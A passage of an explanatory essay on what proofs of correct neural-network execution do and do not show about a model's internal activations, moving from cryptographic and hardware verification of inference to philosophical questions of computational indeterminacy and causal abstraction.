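# What a proof of correct execution leaves open about a neural network's internal computation

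## Execution proofs, activations and the kinds of claim made about them

An execution proof is evidence that a particular neural network turned a given input into a given output. Demand for such proofs arises because companies that sell language models run them on their own servers, and the customer just sends a prompt and gets text back. As Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, the customer cannot tell which model wrote the text or whether the server cut the answer short. Interpretability is a separate field, whose researchers try to work out which quantities inside a network carry which information and which of them drive the output. The two fields meet when someone has an execution proof for a past run and wants to say what the network was doing in that run.

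In an invented case, a user of a chat service writes that they have a headache and that their homework is due tomorrow, and asks how many painkillers to take. The assistant tells them to ask a parent before taking anything. A regulator later asks whether the service detects minors. The provider produces this exchange with a cryptographic proof that its model gave that reply, and claims the proof shows that the model "recognised" the user was a child. The regulator's auditor confirms that the proof is valid but rejects the claim about recognition. The model may give that reply to anybody who asks about pills. Or the word "homework" alone may have prompted the reply, in which case a teacher who mentioned homework would have got the same advice.

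The auditor and the provider agree about the cryptography. Their disagreement is easier to understand once we know what the network computed and which part of that computation the proof covers.

### What the network computes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training leaves behind, billions of them in a large language model, and they normally stay the same from one request to the next. The input also becomes a list of numbers, and the network multiplies and adds its way through them, layer by layer, until it reaches a set of output scores. One such run is a forward pass. An activation is any intermediate value that the network computes along the way. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write the rule for a single unit *j* as

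$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where *G<sub>j</sub>* is the set of units that feed into *j*, the *a<sub>i</sub>* are their activations, the *w<sub>ij</sub>* are the weights on the connections, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Suppose two units feed into *j*, with activations 2 and −1 and weights 0.5 and 3, and φ turns negative numbers into zero. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so *a<sub>j</sub>* is 0. Anybody with the weights and the inputs can check this, and the check involves nothing about children or medicine.

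A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, a forward pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one token, and the system appends it to the text. A 200-token reply therefore takes about 200 steps. Sampling often involves chance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which the system adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a seed, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

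Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer's components all read from and add to a shared running vector called the residual stream. Each token has one such vector at each layer, so a number in it can be identified by its layer, token position and place in the vector. The full list of activations is called the trace. Solberg counts about 600 billion entries in the trace for one text of 16,384 tokens run through Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model.

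A proof about a run has to identify the weights without publishing them. It does this with a commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data so that nobody can change the data later without detection. The simplest kind is a hash. The provider runs the file of weights through a hash function and publishes the resulting short digest, and any change to the file would give a different digest. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider publishes the commitment once and then sends a proof with each answer. The commitment identifies which weights the proof is about, but it is not evidence that they are any good.

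### Three ways to evidence an execution

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The provider writes the whole forward pass as a system of equations over whole numbers and proves that it holds values satisfying all of them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a set-up in which the public part consists of the model's architecture, the input, the output and the commitment to the weights. The private part, called the witness, consists of the weights and any intermediate values the equations need. The checker doesn't need to see the weights or trust the provider. Producing the proof takes extra computing time. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it, even though it is not zero-knowledge and its proofs reveal some information about the trace.

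Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software present at launch, and the signature chains back to the manufacturer. This measurement covers the server program but not the weights. In one design, from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured server computes a digest of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the signed evidence. The checker trusts the digest after reading the server's source code. This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that it moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that attestation proves the identity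 of the code, not that the code is benign.

Re-execution is the simplest of the three. A checker who has the weights, the full input and the seed runs the model again and compares the results. Song notes that a customer of a closed model never has these, so the method suits an auditor with privileged access. Even then, a second run may not reproduce the output exactly, because computers round after every addition, the order of additions depends on how busy the server is, and the tiny differences that result can change which token is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no randomness in the sampling, gave 80 different outputs. They find that over 98% of individual tokens match when the seed is shared, so their checker measures how large the mismatches are and gives a statistical verdict.

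All three count here as execution proofs, and a past forward pass (or run of passes) that has one is an attested pass. The exact statements that current systems prove differ in important ways, but none is about what the model recognised.

### Four kinds of claim about one answer

The weakest claim the provider can make about the painkiller reply is that the execution was correct, meaning that the committed weights, given this conversation and seed, produce this reply. Any of the three methods above provides the right kind of evidence for this, and the auditor has already accepted it.

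Another kind of claim is a value claim, for instance that at layer 20, at the last token of the user's message, entry 1,412 of the residual stream was 7.3. Like the first claim, it is a plain factual claim that is either true or false. An execution proof usually doesn't establish it, even though the number had to exist for the proof to go through. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof system for auditing trained language models that commits to every activation without revealing any of them to the auditor. Attested hardware keeps activations in encrypted memory. To support a value claim, the provider has to reveal the number and tie it to the attested pass. *NanoZK* (2026) may offer a way to do this, because it proves each layer separately and commits to the activations that enter and leave it. The other way is a replay, which means running the committed weights again on the recorded inputs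 to recompute the activations. Because of the rounding problem, a replay may well return 7.29, so the claim should include a tolerance.

A value claim can be mistaken for a stronger claim. Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations and outputs a score for some property. Suppose the provider has a probe called "child user" that gave 0.93 on this run. Once the probe's weights are fixed, computing its score is more arithmetic on the trace, so "the probe gave 0.93" is a value claim that a proof could cover in full. The proof would not cover the label "child user", which the probe's maker chose.

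A causal claim is about a run that never happened, for example that the reply would have been a dose if that entry had been 0 instead of 7.3. No record of the actual run can settle such a claim, however complete. Testing it requires an intervention, which means rerunning the model with an input or an activation deliberately changed and observing the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls one such intervention, patching, a fundamental approach in the field. In the painkiller case, an analyst might take the activation from a run where the user is plainly an adult, insert it into a replay of the original run, and see whether the advice changes. The altered run is a new execution, so the original proof does not cover it. A positive result may also be incomplete, since Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

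The representational claim is that the activation stood for "the user is a child". How much evidence this needs depends on what "stood for" means, and people who study representation disagree about that. In the loosest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not the system uses that information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The provider could probably show that the activation meets this standard, but many other activations in the same run could meet it too, because the conversation contains clues to the user's age and the network processes all of them. The usual objection is that correlation is not enough for representation. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of smoke, which is a sign of fire but does not represent it in any meaningful way.

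Harding (2023) proposed a stricter standard with three criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activation to get the property wrong. For the painkiller reply, this means showing that the activation differs between children and adults across many conversations, that the model relies on the difference when it gives advice, and that it treats an adult who triggers the activation as a child. *Representation in large language models* drops the third criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, while *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) insists that whatever can represent must be able to misrepresent. The criterion seems worth keeping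 for an auditor either way, because looking for mistaken cases could reveal that the activation follows the word "homework" and has little to do with age.

Showing that an activation carries information about age takes many conversations, and one attested pass covers only one case. Claiming that the activation represents age also requires causal evidence on Harding's standard but not on the loose one, so it is worth asking anyone who says "represents" which standard they mean. The provider's stronger term, "recognised", applies only if the user really is a child, which no analysis of the network can establish.

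If the provider published everything, including the weights and the trace, the value claims would be settled and the auditor could run interventions. But the auditor would still have to interpret the numbers, and several interpretations can fit the same numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless as an explanation of its behaviour in a specific context.

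### Two things called a circuit

Cryptographers and interpretability researchers both use the word "circuit", which adds to the confusion. An arithmetic circuit is the system of equations that a zero-knowledge proof checks. In the systems that Gong and colleagues study, it covers the entire forward pass in fixed-point arithmetic, with public rounding rules and lookup tables for the non-linear functions. The architecture determines the circuit, which includes every step because a prover could cheat at any step left out.

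In interpretability, a circuit is meant to include only a small part of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the word for a sparse subset of components or connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task when the analyst preserves it and intervenes on the rest. The subset found depends on the task, the kind of intervention and how much performance counts as substantial. If the provider reports that "we verified the circuit", the auditor should ask whether that means a circuit of this kind or the arithmetic circuit. A proof that every equation in the arithmetic circuit holds does not identify which components are responsible for the advice to ask a parent.

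### Two senses of "why"

"Why did it say this?" can also mean two things. It can be a question about what in the run caused the output, such as the mention of homework, a hidden instruction or the activation at layer 20, or about what in training produced weights that give this output for this input. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, distinguishes why a model did something on a given input from why it developed the behaviour at all, and argues that interpretability work typically addresses only the first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the field has mostly described the mechanisms that networks learn and has left open how those mechanisms form.

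Answering the question about the run requires interventions on the attested pass, while answering the one about training requires the training data or a record of the training process. An early example of the latter is *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021), which tracked every weight update to split an activation into contributions from individual training steps, though the method did not extend to transformers. A more common tool is the influence function, which estimates how much an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Barez and colleagues report that the original version does poorly on real networks because it assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, and that later versions relax this assumption.

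An execution proof answers neither question. It establishes that the output follows from the weights and the input, but not what would have happened with a different input or activation. It also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't show how training produced them. The proof would have the same form and establish the same thing whether the provider had trained the model on thousands of examples of teenagers asking about medicine or the habit of deferring to parents had come by accident from old forum posts.

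## Reading what was actually proved

The auditor in the painkiller case accepted the provider's proof, which means only that a checking program took the proof and a public statement as input and returned "accept". The statement determines what the auditor learned, and published systems prove quite different statements.

### The usual relation

Call the architecture *A*, the input *x*, the output *y* and the published commitment Com(*W*), or *C* for short. In the set-up that Gong and colleagues describe, the checker should accept exactly when

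$$\text{there exist weights } W \text{ such that } W \text{ opens } C \ \text{ and } \ A(W, x) = y.$$

"Opens" means that *W* is data to which *C* is a commitment.

| Part | In the painkiller case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | number of layers, their widths and how they connect | public |
| *x*, *y* | the conversation and the reply | public |
| *C* | the short string that fixes the weights | public |
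| *W* | the weights | hidden, and only said to exist |
| activations | the 7.3 at layer 20 | hidden, and absent from the statement |

Song points out that proving only that the hidden data exist would establish almost nothing for his own system's commitments. A hash turns data of any length into a short string, so almost any such string is the hash of some file, even if nobody could ever find that file. Designers therefore aim for a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who passes the check must hold the hidden data, in the sense that somebody with a full view of the prover's work could extract them.

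Even then, the relation ties the reply only to the weights the provider committed to. Gong and colleagues note that it involves no outside reference model, so if the provider committed to the wrong file, later proofs are still valid but are about that wrong file. The relation doesn't fix a time either. A provider can answer first and build the proof weeks later, when an auditor picks that answer, by rerunning the computation or using stored values. More generally, Gong and colleagues find that a valid proof does not show which algorithmic path led to the output or how much computation the provider did.

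Zero knowledge has a precise meaning that matters a good deal to anyone hoping to interpret the run. A proof is zero-knowledge if a simulator, which is a procedure that sees only the public statement, could produce something the checker cannot tell apart from the real proof. The simulator never sees an activation. So the auditor, who receives nothing the simulator couldn't have made, has received nothing about the activations beyond what already follows from the public statement. The proof may depend on the 7.3 at layer 20, but it gives the auditor no number to interpret. Song's design aims to hide even the number of layers, in which case the auditor could not confirm from the proof that the model has a layer 20. (The current version still gives away some coarse dimensions.)

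Dropping zero knowledge does not help much. The proofs in Solberg's system reveal only randomly weighted sums over whole arrays of values in the trace, and nobody could read an individual value off one of those sums.

### FlashProve-Next in detail

FlashProve-Next, which the independent researcher Song described in a preprint of November 2026, is a proof system for commercial chat services. Its statement differs from the usual relation because, in Song's words, it is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". The provider proves that it holds a trace that fits the committed configuration and produces the reply, and that the parts of the trace that break the rules stay below public limits. A provider that had discarded the original activations could compute a new trace overnight on other machines and prove that one instead. Song argues that this is not a way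 to cheat, because recomputing takes at least as many resources as honest service. For interpretability claims, however, it means that the trace behind the proof may not be the one that existed when the user received the reply.

The system checks a sample of the computation. While the server runs as usual, small read-only hooks record what goes into each matrix multiplication and attention step. After the reply ends, a background program commits to these records. A hash of the commitment and the reply then determines which blocks (each roughly one such step at one token) to check, so the provider cannot choose them. For each sampled block, the proof recomputes the step from its recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output, allowing for rounding.

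Song sets one limit on the share of the computation, weighted by cost, that may fail these checks, and another on the share of generated tokens that may break the sampling rule. Both default to 0.5. If at least half of a pool is bad, a random draw misses the bad half with probability ½ at most, and 105 draws all miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. A provider might retry in the hope of a lucky draw, so Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most

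$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

There are three pools (computation on the input, computation on the reply, and generated tokens), which makes 315 draws per proof.

The guarantee doesn't cover non-compliance below the limits. A run in which just under half of the committed cost is non-compliant still satisfies the statement, and Song writes that a provider could do this on every response and have the proofs accepted. That seems too pessimistic as a forecast, because a single bad block among those sampled makes the proof fail. A run that is 49% bad would survive 105 draws almost as rarely as one that is 50% bad. But smaller bad parts are less likely to be sampled, so the protection is weaker when only a single layer is bad.

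Qwen3-0.6B, the small open model used in most of Song's tests, has 28 layers, each about 3.6% of the computation. Song's accounting also penalises a few neighbouring steps when one goes wrong, but the total stays far below the limit of one half, so a run with layer 20 wrong at every token would satisfy the statement. The draws would probably catch it on any one attempt. A value claim is narrower still, because it concerns one layer at one token. A 1,000-token conversation has 28,000 combinations of layer and token, and the 105 draws on the input side would miss any given one well over nine times in ten, even though each draw also opens several blocks beneath the one selected. The auditor can't check whether layer 20 was in the sample, because the proof also hides the sampled positions. A stricter limit of 0.1 requires 2,073 draws and about 6.6 times the proving work, and an error in one layer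 at one token would still fall far below it.

Song also describes how a provider could cheat by submitting a trace in which the activations for earlier tokens are all zero above layer 6 of an 80-layer model. This would skip 92% of the work on those tokens, but Song estimates that the accounting would register only about 4% of the computation as bad, because each later step is consistent with the zeros beneath it. He puts this out of scope as an exotic attack on the proof system's checks, and he has not measured how it would affect the replies. Still, a trace could satisfy the statement even if its layer 20 activations for the user's message were all zeros.

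The defaults are reasonable for Song's purpose, which was to catch cheats that save money. Such cheats tend to be coarse. Swapping in a smaller model makes nearly everything fail. In his tests on Qwen3-0.6B, quantizing the weights to 4 bits caused failures in blocks that make up 68% of the cost, or 100% under the stricter accounting. Such a proof is useful to a customer who suspects the provider of serving a cheaper model, but it is weak evidence about layer 20.

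A block can pass the check by matching only to within a tolerance. On two small models, the median tolerance was about 0.4% to 2.9% of the value, depending on the operation, or roughly 0.03 to 0.2 for an activation of 7.3. These tolerances do not accumulate across layers, because each check starts from recorded inputs.

Song's prototype has so far proved less than the full design would. In the full 315-draw proof of a Qwen3-0.6B reply, the program followed each sampled block back one level instead of the three in the design. The proof for the larger Qwen3-4B used six draws, a development setting. The 1.49 seconds given for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the preprint's abstract is the time for only one component of the system. That component makes some of the weights public, and Song acknowledges that it does not link its inputs to what the GPU recorded or its outputs to the reply the user saw.

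### Which version of the model the proof is about

Most proof systems avoid floating-point rounding differences by proving the execution of a fixed-point version of the model, in which every value is a whole number with an agreed scale. This version is a different function from the original, with different activations.

Solberg says openly that his proof covers only the whole-number version of the model, not the original weights file, which is in a 16-bit format called BF16. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, if both always picked the likeliest token, their outputs would diverge after about seven tokens. The whole-number version's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is also 8.3% higher. On a general-knowledge exam and a set of school maths problems, however, Solberg finds that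 whole-number versions of the related Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, even though they compute with different numbers.

*FlashProve*, a separate system from Anthropic despite the similar name, makes the same trade. According to Solberg, it proves the execution of a whole-number version of a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and this version's most likely token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. FlashProve's default policy covers only the token that follows a given stretch of text. Had the painkiller provider used that default, the proof would have covered one token of the advice. An optional policy checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but a reply that the provider cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

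How much the rewriting matters depends on which version the provider served. If it served the fixed-point version, the proof covers the pass that produced the reply, but any probe trained on the original model needs to be tested again on the rewritten one. If it served the floating-point original and proved a run of the fixed-point version afterwards, the activations in the proof come from a different pass than the one that produced the user's reply, even if the two outputs match word for word.

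A claim about a single numbered entry of the residual stream is especially easy to invalidate. Solberg's conversion limits extreme values by applying a random rotation to the model and folding it into the weights. In exact arithmetic this kind of rotation leaves the output unchanged, but it mixes the residual stream's coordinates. Entry 1,412 in the proved version is therefore a blend of many original entries, and a finding about the original entry 1,412 does not carry over to it. An analyst who has the rotation can convert between the two versions, but has to know that it was applied.

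Song objects to fixed-point versions because an honest provider whose floating-point run diverges from the whole-number model cannot produce a proof. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking the arithmetic that the server actually uses, but this requires tolerances. Solberg's version has an advantage for value claims because every step has exactly one permissible result. The weights, the input and the seed therefore determine the entire trace, and anyone who has them can recompute an activation to the last bit.

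### What an attestation or a signed receipt states

A hardware attestation certifies that particular software started in a protected region of a genuine chip. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) presents a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. At launch, the processor hashes the software, the weights (or a verifiable pointer to a sealed copy), the scoring rubric and the prompt template. It signs the result with a fresh number from the checker, so nobody can reuse an old report. For each application, the protected program then signs a bundle containing the output and hashes of the submitted file, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output.

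Bicakci lists several things this does not guarantee. The first is the quality of the model, since a badly trained model applied consistently gives bad scores with perfect attestations. The rubric may be flawed, and the training data may have biased the model for or against certain institutions. The chip's keys or firmware may be compromised, and the cleaning step may have missed an instruction that an applicant hid in the document. The bundle also contains no activations, which the list doesn't mention. An auditor could learn from the bundle that the approved model processed the painkiller question, but would learn nothing about layer 20.

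Signed receipts establish less. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a receipt to the responses of existing services. The issuer, typically the provider, hashes the request and the response and signs the two hashes together. For streamed text, each piece's hash includes the previous one, which reveals missing or reordered pieces. The customer can choose which fields of the request the signature covers, so readers should check which fields are covered before relying on a receipt.

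Guan says a receipt does not prove that the answer is true, that no hidden prompt exists, or that the service used particular weights or hardware. If the issuer is dishonest, the receipt proves only that this issuer signed it. In the painkiller case, a receipt could settle an argument over whether the user had mentioned homework, but it wouldn't show that a neural network wrote the reply.

### What proofs cost at present

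Proving times have fallen quickly. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve's own system covers every generated token, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. In April 2026 Bicakci still judged that zero-knowledge proofs took too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters, though the figures from November look different.

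| System | Model | Hardware | What the proof covers | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | every layer, 4,096 tokens; not zero-knowledge | 92.5 s |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | every layer, 16,384 tokens; not zero-knowledge | 398 s |
| FlashProve (as Solberg reports) | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 | 1,024-token stretches in batches of 24, one token checked in each by default; zero-knowledge | about 111 tokens per second |
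| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Qwen3-0.6B | one RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 315 draws from a 152-token run | 3,878 s |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Qwen3-0.6B | one RTX 6000D | 153 draws, with a random seed from outside the provider | about 570 s |

Solberg estimates that the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. In Song's two runs, proving the reply took roughly 1,000 and 100 times as long as generating it, so he suggests proving about 1% of responses, picked at random. For comparison, he cites a measurement in which hardware protection cut an H100's throughput by 2.9% under heavy load and 15.4% with one request at a time.

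The speeds in different rows are not comparable because the systems prove different statements. Nor are they comparable with the speed of the Llama-2-70B proof reported in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026). Song notes that this proof took 1,259 seconds in a single run, covered 5 of 163 blocks, and was not zero-knowledge.

Published times for the same proof system can differ. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives 33.6 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier proof system, on a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,024 tokens, 341 times as long as running the model without a proof. Anchuri and colleagues report 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size. The lower figure excludes one-off set-up, which may explain part of the gap, and differences in hardware may explain more of it. Anchuri and colleagues' own protocol commits to a whole trace in 5.8 milliseconds, but it replaces the usual cryptographic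 assumptions with the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces.

Some published times are projections rather than measurements. *NanoZK* projects its GPU times from CPU runs on much smaller layers, according to its appendix. Checking times also need careful reading. The 10.1 milliseconds in Song's abstract is for a small test arithmetic circuit, while checking the proof of a full reply takes nearly 11 seconds.

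### Questions to put to a proof

An auditor with a valid proof in hand, and an interpretability claim that leans on it, can ask the provider:

- Who published the commitment, when, and what links it to the model that the claim is about?
- Does the proof concern the arithmetic that the server used or a fixed-point version? If a fixed-point version, did the user's reply come from it?
- Which tokens does it cover, and would a shortened reply have passed?
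- Did the system check every step or a sample? How many draws did this particular proof use, and how much of the run could have been wrong?
- How far may a recorded value be from the exact one?
- Is the statement about values that the provider holds or about what a machine did, and whose signature or hardware does it rest on?
- Does the auditor receive any activation at all, or a way to tie one to this run?
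- Did the program that produced the proof implement the whole published design, or a reduced version of it?

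## Why one verified pass fits several interpretations

Several interpretations would still fit even if the auditor got good answers to all of these questions and also received the activations with a way to verify that they came from the run. A network with two inputs is enough to show why.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The inputs *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The network has two hidden units and one output:

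$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

| *a* | *b* | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so the network computes the function called exclusive-or.

Suppose the provider proves the pass at (1, 0) and reveals its values: *h*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0, *y* = 1. One analyst thinks *h*<sub>1</sub> counts the ones among the inputs, another thinks it indicates whether any input is one, and a third thinks it copies *a*. All three are right about this pass because *a* is the only input equal to one. The third interpretation fails at (0, 1), where *h*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *a* is 0, and anyone with the weights can work this out. An auditor who has only a zero-knowledge proof, without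 the weights, can't do this check. Eight of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs give 1 at (1, 0).

Proving all four passes would get rid of the copying idea, but it wouldn't separate "count" from "any". Both come with a complete account of the output. On the first, *y* is the count, minus two if both inputs are one. On the second, *y* is 1 if any input is one and they are not both one. The two analysts group the values of *h*<sub>1</sub> differently: counting keeps 0, 1 and 2 apart, while "any" treats 1 and 2 as the same answer. (An intervention on *h*<sub>1</sub> could separate them.)

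The numbers do rule out some groupings. If an analyst grouped 0 and 1 together, *h*<sub>1</sub> would indicate whether both inputs are one, which *h*<sub>2</sub> already indicates. Both hidden units would then indicate "not both one" at (0, 0) and at (1, 0), so this grouping could not explain why *y* is 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

Different weights can also produce the same outputs. Doubling the weights going into *h*<sub>1</sub> makes it ReLU(2*a* + 2*b*), with values 0, 2, 2 and 4. Halving its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.5 then keeps *y* the same in every row. Any positive factor *c* works if the outgoing weight is divided by *c*, because ReLU(*cx*) = *c* · ReLU(*x*). In the first network, *h*<sub>1</sub> exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are one. An analyst who applied that rule to the second network would be wrong at (1, 0), where *h*<sub>1</sub> is 2.

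The two networks have different weights and therefore different cryptographic commitments, so a proof about one doesn't apply to the other. But an auditor who sees only the commitment, the inputs and the outputs can't tell which network the provider committed to.

### Swapping what 1 means

So far 1 has meant true and 0 has meant false, but we can reverse this convention without changing any of the numbers. For example, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 1 only in the last row, where both inputs are 1. If 1 means true, *h*<sub>2</sub> is true only when both inputs are true, so it computes AND. If 1 means false instead, *h*<sub>2</sub> is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes OR.

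| Quantity | Values in the four rows | If 1 means true | If 1 means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*<sub>1</sub>, with 1 and 2 grouped | 0, 1, 1, 2 | OR | AND |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> | 0, 0, 0, 1 | AND | OR |
| *y* | 0, 1, 1, 0 | exclusive-or | equality |

Under the usual convention, the proved pass reads as "*a* is true, *b* is false, and it is true that exactly one of them is true". Under the reversed convention, it reads as "*a* is false, *b* is true, and it is false that they are equal". Both statements are correct, and the same proof supports them.

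Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) illustrates it with an electronic gate whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. The gate computes AND if high means true, and OR if low means true. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf call the table of voltages the gate's grounding function, and a consistent assignment of symbols to the voltages a labelling. If one grounding function has two labellings that are not logically equivalent, they hold that it is indeterminate which function the device computes. They credit the engineer Ralph Slutz with essentially the same example in about 1950.

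A few functions survive the swap unchanged, such as NOT, but most do not. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, put the number of affected gates with two inputs at 12 out of 16. The affected share grows quickly with the number of inputs *n*, because only

$$2^{2^{n-1}} \ \text{ of the } \ 2^{2^{n}}$$

possible functions are immune. With five inputs, that is 65,536 out of about 4.3 billion.

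Activations in real networks are rarely just 0 or 1, but Fresco and colleagues extend the argument to continuous quantities. Suppose a box outputs a voltage equal to the sum of its two input voltages. The box adds if the voltages stand for numbers, and multiplies if they stand for the logarithms of numbers. They argue that the same ambiguity applies to a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects. A language model's output scores allow a similar choice because they act as logarithms of unnormalised probabilities. A component that adds to the score for "parent" also multiplies the odds of "parent", so it can correctly be described as adding or multiplying.

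The count-or-any problem differs slightly from the label swap. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* separates how to group physical states from how to interpret the groups, and an analyst who settles one question must still settle the other.

### What might settle it

One answer is that what a system computes depends on what its states represent. *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir 2018) argues for this on the grounds that some physical systems implement several automata at the same time and in the same physical properties. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir gives the example of a gate connected to a robot arm. If high input voltages represent pressure on the left and right sides of the arm's grip, and a high output represents pressure on either side, the gate computes OR. If low input voltages represent pressure instead, and a low output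 represents pressure on both sides, the same gate computes AND.

If Shagrir is right, a complete trace doesn't contain everything that makes "*h*<sub>2</sub> computes AND" true. His view also makes it harder to infer what a component represents from what it computes. If the function a component computes depends on what the component represents, a provider would be arguing in a circle by citing that function as evidence that the component represents the user's age.

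Frances Egan, whose theory Shagrir was criticising, disagrees in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She holds that the gate's response to each voltage is a causal fact, and that once all of those responses are specified, nothing is left for content to determine. She regards talk of what the voltages represent as a gloss on the causal facts. For our small network, her answer amounts to the four-row table. This suits a provider, because a proof can cover such a table. But her view would also make "the model recognised a child" a gloss, and the regulator had asked about recognition.

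Other accounts look to the mechanism. Joe Dewhurst's proposal, which Fresco and Miłkowski discuss, classifies devices by their physical structure. Taken to its extreme, it implies that no two devices ever compute the same thing. Fresco and Miłkowski instead compare the number of distinct signals, the number of processing units and the relations between inputs and outputs, which makes an electrical AND gate equivalent to a hydraulic one. But they accept that each gate could still compute either of two functions, depending on how its signals are labelled.

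A related answer appeals to biological function, the sense in which the heart is for pumping blood. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, imagine plankton that drift in the dark, swim up when both of their light sensors register bright light, and move sideways in between. Their visual system computes AND if this behaviour evolved because it brings them to food near the surface, and OR if it evolved because moving at any sign of light gets them away from competitors. Applying such functions to computation is controversial. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, points out that computation is supposed to be independent of the physical medium, while biological functions are sensitive to physical properties. For a trained network, the closest thing to evolution is presumably training, so an auditor who accepts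 this answer would need the training record.

The last answer is that nothing settles which function a device computes. Fresco and colleagues think this may be true, and they don't see it as a problem, since a brain might reuse one structure for several tasks. But they expect a scientist who prefers one description to give a reason beyond the device's own inputs and outputs. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir are more hopeful about finding such reasons. They argue that the methods scientists use to choose between physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description.

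An auditor doesn't have to take sides in this debate, because none of these answers lets anybody infer "AND" or "child" from the proved numbers alone. The label swap matters less for a chat service than for a bare logic gate, because the tokenizer's table links numbers to pieces of text, so nobody can swap "ask a parent" for its opposite. The swap matters more if the provider's evidence comes from a separate classifier that outputs 0 or 1. The auditor then needs a document, dated before the incident, specifying which number means "minor".

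The results on neural networks show that even when the meaning of the inputs and outputs is fixed, the activations in between can fit many interpretations.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define when a network implements an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the definition. An algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For exclusive-or, these could be "any input is one" and "both inputs are one", followed by an output that is true if the first holds and the second doesn't. A map translates states of the network into values of these variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if two conditions hold:

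- Every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network.
- Setting a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as setting the corresponding activations in the network.

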